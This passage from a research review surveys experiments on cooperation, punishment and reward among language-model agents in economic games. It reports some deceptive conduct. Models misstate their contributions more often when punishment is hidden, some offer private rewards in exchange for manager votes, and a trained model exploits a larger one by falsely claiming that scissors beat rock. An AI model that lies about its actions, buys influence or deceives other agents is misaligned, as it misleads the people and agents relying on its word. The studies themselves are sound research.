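A positive number in the last column means that high contributors received more punishment than low contributors. Three of the models showed this antisocial pattern, and only the largest clearly targeted low contributors. Retaliation doesn't seem to be the reason. Being punished hardly changed how likely a player was to punish in the next round, and two of the three models already punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had a reason to retaliate. Teo warns that these patterns are unstable, because they change direction with model size and shift with the wording of the prompt.

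The models seem to have responded little to the incentives the fines created, so poor aim can't explain the whole result. If the last column counts punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, then a player in the 32-billion group lost about 0.75 tokens in fines for each token it held back, and saved only 0.6. Free riding was no longer profitable, yet contributions didn't rise. In the 1.5-billion group, each token contributed cost 0.6 in the game and about 1.9 in fines, but contributions fell by only 2.2. This fits Teo's broader finding that the models contribute about the same amount throughout a game, whereas people contribute less over time when nobody can punish.

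The true amount of punishment may have been higher, because Teo's program counted unreadable answers as no punishment. Other models respond differently. Avalon-M1, for example, contributed far more with a punishment stage than without one.

### Prompted models that choose between reward and punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models decide whether to reward or punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each player joined either a group whose members could reward or punish one another or a group whose members could not. Players who joined the group with rewards and punishments had 20 more tokens to spend on them. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient.

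The models, tested in early 2025, all rewarded more often than they punished. They used between 0 and 0.88 punishments for every reward, while people in the experiment that inspired the study used 1.66.

Rewards in this game only move tokens between players, so they can't make a group richer, but each punishment destroys 4 tokens. If nobody contributes or punishes, each player earns 40 per round, and every token contributed adds 0.6 to the average. The fourth column below applies this calculation to the models' contributions. The difference between that column and the last is roughly the earnings lost to punishment.

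| Model | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Payoff expected from contributions alone | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 0.88 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

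Llama contributed the most, slightly more than people had, but GPT-4o earned the most because it hardly ever punished. Llama rewarded about 17 times as often as it punished, yet its few punishments destroyed more than a third of what the group gained from contributing. The o3-mini groups contributed more than half of their tokens but earned less than they would have by doing nothing, although this result comes from a single run.

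These numbers don't show that rewards kept the models cooperating. Each model chose its own mix of sanctions, so the experiment has no group that could only reward or only punish. GPT-4o might have contributed just as much without rewards or punishments. Players also received new labels in every round, so they couldn't return a favour to a particular player or withhold rewards from one who gave none.

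The title refers to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models generally contributed less than the others. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions, and often wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series, so the difference may not hold for other reasoning models.

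### Managers who can punish and reward

In August 2026, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues tested a form of central enforcement in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. One of five players became the manager, who saw what everyone contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the target 3.

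In the most striking result, Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. But models in the groups with a manager could also talk to each other. In separate runs without a manager, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. It raised Qwen Plus's from 0% to 62%, within the 56–76% range reached with various kinds of manager. The manager therefore added little to the effect of communication. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) likewise found that letting models send a one-word message raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 48%.

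The results also vary a lot by chance. Grok scored both 16% and 4.5% under identical conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise scored both 96% and 55.5%. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% in groups where it contributed only half of its tokens.

Mixed groups, each containing five of the six models, are a better test of the manager because they could communicate with or without one. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the five mixes that included Qwen cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, and the mix without Qwen did so 99.5% of the time. A manager therefore seems to help when a group contains a persistent free rider, although each mix played only two games without a manager.

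When a manager from one model family led four workers from another, it spent nothing on its powers to punish and reward, yet the workers cooperated at least 91% of the time. The possibility of a sanction may have been enough, as it is in the evolutionary models once everyone cooperates, but these groups could also talk, which may have helped.

Some models became less honest when punishment was secret. Seyedin and colleagues measured how often players contributed much less or more than they had announced. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, the rate was 0% for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok. When targets weren't told who had punished them, the rates rose to 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%. Qwen's rate was about 21% either way. The increases are small, given that each condition had only five runs. The targets could probably also guess who had punished them, because only the manager could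 punish.

The power to reward created a different problem, because players who wanted to become manager could privately offer rewards in exchange for votes. Claude and Qwen did this even when the job was unpaid. Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok did it only when the job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, and GPT-4o never did it.

The software also allows managers who can only punish or only reward, but none of the twelve experiments compares them.

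### Reputation and repeated play among prompted models

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (February 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested how much models contribute when others can see what they do. They ran 108 sessions with ten agents each, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Agents saw each of the others' contributions in half of the sessions and only the average in the other half. The researchers also varied whether the agents knew that the game would end after ten rounds, and replaced up to two agents with programs that always contributed everything.

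When contributions were hidden and there were no generous programs, DeepSeek-V3, the baseline, reduced the share of its wealth that it contributed by about 3 percentage points per round, or 28 points over the game. Either making contributions public or adding one generous program cancelled this decline. Public records had this effect even though agents could not punish or reward anyone in particular and could respond only by changing their own contribution to the pool.

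After ten rounds, each agent played a single round with nine strangers and no record of past contributions. Earlier play alongside generous programs made no overall difference. GPT-4.1 contributed very little unless it had come from a public group with two such programs, while Gemini remained generous. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm. One would expect this from a prompted model, since only a short summary of the agent's beliefs carried over from the earlier game.

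A prompted model can also contribute more when a game is open-ended, but perhaps only because of the prompt's wording. Teo told some groups that the game would last ten rounds and others that it had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended game. A player that calculates its advantage should also contribute less in a final round, when nobody can respond afterwards. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model contributed its usual amount in all but one setting. The smaller models didn't react to either change.

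#### Selection among prompted models

A population of prompted models can change without training if the more successful agents survive. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was among the first studies of reputation and punishment in such a population. Twelve agents each wrote a strategy for a donation game in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Donors could see how a recipient had treated others, and no two agents met twice. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

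Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude's strategies became more elaborate over the generations, and some considered how a recipient's own past recipients had treated others. This resembles the assessment rules that distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. When agents could see reputations and also spend resources to punish, the Claude groups became richer still, but the Gemini and GPT-4o groups didn't. Results also differed between runs of the same model, apparently because the first generation happened to write different strategies.

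*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger populations without reputation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote thousands of strategies as computer programs, half under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to benefit the group. The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. When simulated users copied the setups that earned more, populations that played in groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish and earned little. A player in such a group can't reward or punish anyone individually, and Willis and colleagues note that reputation is harder to use in games with many players.

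In both studies, as in the evolutionary models, selection changed which strategies were common, but no model learned from its own payoffs.

### Training models on their own payoffs

Reinforcement learning can remove the cooperative behavior seen in prompted models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play against themselves in three two-player games. They rewarded each player only for its own payoff, using a version of GRPO adapted to multi-round games. Every model ended up greedy in all three games.

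One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. All the models at first earned more than greedy players would, but lost this advantage as training went on. The result is the same as in many studies of simpler agents, even though language models start out inclined to cooperate.

In a more complicated game, called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors and 1 to the other, but each player knows only its own hand. The players exchange messages, then each says how many coins it wants, and the game scales the claims down if they add up to more than ten. The group earns the most when both report their hands truthfully and the player who values the coins more takes them all. If the winning hand alternates between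 them, each then averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Models trained on their own payoff reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins anyway. Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' payoffs, and these learned to cooperate almost perfectly. However, they did badly against greedy partners:

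| What training rewarded | Payoff with a partner trained the same way | Payoff with a greedy partner | The greedy partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocity (Advantage Alignment) | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A shared reward therefore works well if one designer trains all the agents, as it did for Jha and colleagues' teams, but it is risky for an agent that will meet other owners' agents. Greedy players earned slightly more against the cooperators than the cooperators earned among themselves, so an owner would have no reason to make its own agent less greedy.

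### Training with a penalty or a shared reward

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, is the training study that comes closest to comparing penalties with rewards. It applies training signals like those in their 2023 work on simple agents to Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a tit-for-tat program or another learning model. One version of the training penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and another rewarded it for the two players' combined payoff.

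Both signals could teach the model to cooperate. They could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had first learned from the game's own payoffs. Some of the strategies carried over to other simple games that the model hadn't trained on.

The two signals differ in more than their sign, so the study can't show whether penalties or rewards work better for training. In the prisoner's dilemma where a cooperator gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3, cooperation always raises the combined payoff by 2, even if the partner defects every time. Training on the combined payoff therefore favours unconditional cooperation, which greedy partners exploited in Piche and colleagues' experiment. The penalty, as in the 2023 work, allows the model to defect against a defector but doesn't train it to do so.

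The penalty and the combined payoff require different information. To apply the penalty, a designer only has to know what the partner did in the last round and what counts as cooperating. To use the combined payoff, the designer has to know how much the partner earned, which may be impossible if the partner belongs to someone else. But it doesn't require anyone to label actions as cooperation or defection, so it is easier to apply to new games.

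#### Whether the training carries over

The new games in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* were also small matrix games, so success in them is weak evidence about behavior in more realistic settings. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 follow-up to this line of work, used a harder test. It trained models with moral rewards on games described only in numbers, with no moral language, and then tested them in interactive environments with unrelated content, where the training reduced harmful actions by up to 35%.

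This happened only when the models had trained on repeated public goods games that matched their ability. Training on reciprocity between two players, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, didn't carry over, possibly because a model can play tit-for-tat by simply responding to its partner's last move, while a public goods game gives it more reason to learn about effects on a whole group. The result makes it doubtful that cooperation learned in a prisoner's dilemma would spread to a model's other work.

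Training on moral problems described in words can also carry over to new ones. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score for following duty-based ethics from 0.21 to 0.66 on dilemmas unlike those in its training. Training for virtue ethics was much less successful. These tests involved a single model responding to written dilemmas, so no other agent could exploit it or retaliate.

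Designers can also use such incentives to improve a team's work. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, had language models contribute to a shared answer one after another, and trained them with incentives that made contributing worthwhile. The teams did better than single models on reasoning, mathematics, coding and language tasks, and about as well as much larger models. The comparison with single models does not show how much of the gain came from the incentives.

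### Training for reciprocity

Training an agent to respond in kind may avoid the weaknesses of both selfish and unconditionally cooperative training. Piche and colleagues did this with a method called Advantage Alignment, which some of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage *a*, or how much better than expected it turned out for the agent. Advantage Alignment uses

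*a* + β × *H* × *b*

where *b* is the partner's advantage from the same action, *H* adds up the agent's own earlier advantages with more weight on recent ones, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose an action lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that β is 1. Ordinary training uses −1 and makes the action less likely. If the agent has recently done well, with *H* = 2, the new method uses −1 + 2 × 3 = 5 and makes the action more likely. If the agent has done badly, with *H* = −2, the method uses −1 − 2 × 3 = −7 and makes the action even less likely than ordinary training would. The agent thus learns to be generous only when it has recently done well.

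Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters learned something like tit-for-tat this way. In Trust-and-Split, they mostly cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy partners. In one game, an agent claimed coins it valued less after its partner had been greedy, then cooperated again once the partner did. Claiming more coins punishes the partner but also raises the agent's own payoff in that round, so the agents avoid the problem that keeps simple learners from learning punishment that lowers their own payoff.

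The method also changed how other learners behaved. When Piche and colleagues trained an ordinary selfish model against a fixed copy of one of these agents, it learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned more reward. When they trained another selfish model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model run with little reasoning, it learned to exploit that model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock so that its opponent would ask for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced similar exploitation.

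The training is not reliable, however. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, which is close to the maximum of 50. All three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The designer also has to know the partner's advantages during training, although the finished agent doesn't need them. A company could train copies of its own model together and then deploy one among unfamiliar agents.

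The method does not directly show whether reward or punishment matters more, because the same term in the formula produces both. One could test this by keeping the term only when *H* is positive, so that agents learn to repay good treatment, or only when it is negative, so that they learn to respond to bad treatment.

### How far to trust these experiments

#### Cooperation may be a fixed habit

Language models' training data includes a great deal of text about these games, including what researchers consider the cooperative choice. A group of identical models may therefore cooperate because each repeats a familiar answer, not because any of them responds to the others or to the incentives.

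*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with five newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players started with 40 units each and contributed to a common pool over ten rounds. The target was 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the pool fell short at the end, all players lost their remaining savings with a known probability.

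At a risk of 10%, a group that contributes nothing keeps 36 units per player on average, while a group that just reaches the target keeps 20. Contributing benefits the group only when the risk is above 50%. Yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. At low risk, cooperating lost the group nearly half of what it could have kept.

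When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but their contributions barely changed, so misunderstanding the game doesn't fully explain their behavior. The models also failed to adapt to their partners. When five programmed players always contributed enough to reach the target without help, the best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so.

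A fine works by changing which action has the higher payoff, so a prompted model that contributes the same amount whatever the stakes will seem unaffected by fines, much as Teo's models did. Training can change this, as the greedy models in Piche and colleagues' experiment show. Punishment could therefore still work in training even if prompted models respond weakly to it, and training could reduce the high cooperation seen in prompted models.

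#### Wording can change the result

Huynh and colleagues removed hints about equal shares from the prompt and replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones, which made no clear difference. Telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered did reduce most of the contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk, as a well-informed group should.

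*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, and found that they often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their own payoff.

The name given to a sanction can have a large effect on contributions, but with no clear pattern. Teo described the same costly sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or the assignment of points. In the last round, the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens with the punishment wording and 5.9 with the points wording. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed the most with the fee wording. These differences are larger than the average effect of allowing punishment in the same study, so an experiment with a single wording could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

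Earlier games in the prompt can also affect payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou took models through a series of increasingly complex games before a repeated public goods game with punishment. This preparation lowered the models' payoffs by 27%, although the researchers had expected it to help.

#### The models are small or old, and the groups are small

None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026. The training studies used models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, and even the newest prompted models were mostly cheaper versions meant for large-scale use.

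It is hard to predict how stronger models would behave because the existing results conflict. Teo's largest model was the only one that clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors, but it also contributed the least. Reasoning models contributed less than others in early 2025, while the newer models in Huynh and colleagues' experiment contributed even when contributing was pointless. A more capable model may be better both at recognising that a fine makes defection unprofitable and at finding ways to avoid the fine.

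The studies of training on social dilemmas also mostly used pairs of players. In a pair, each player can respond directly to the other's last move, and second-order free riding can't arise in the same way, because neither player can leave the punishing to someone else.
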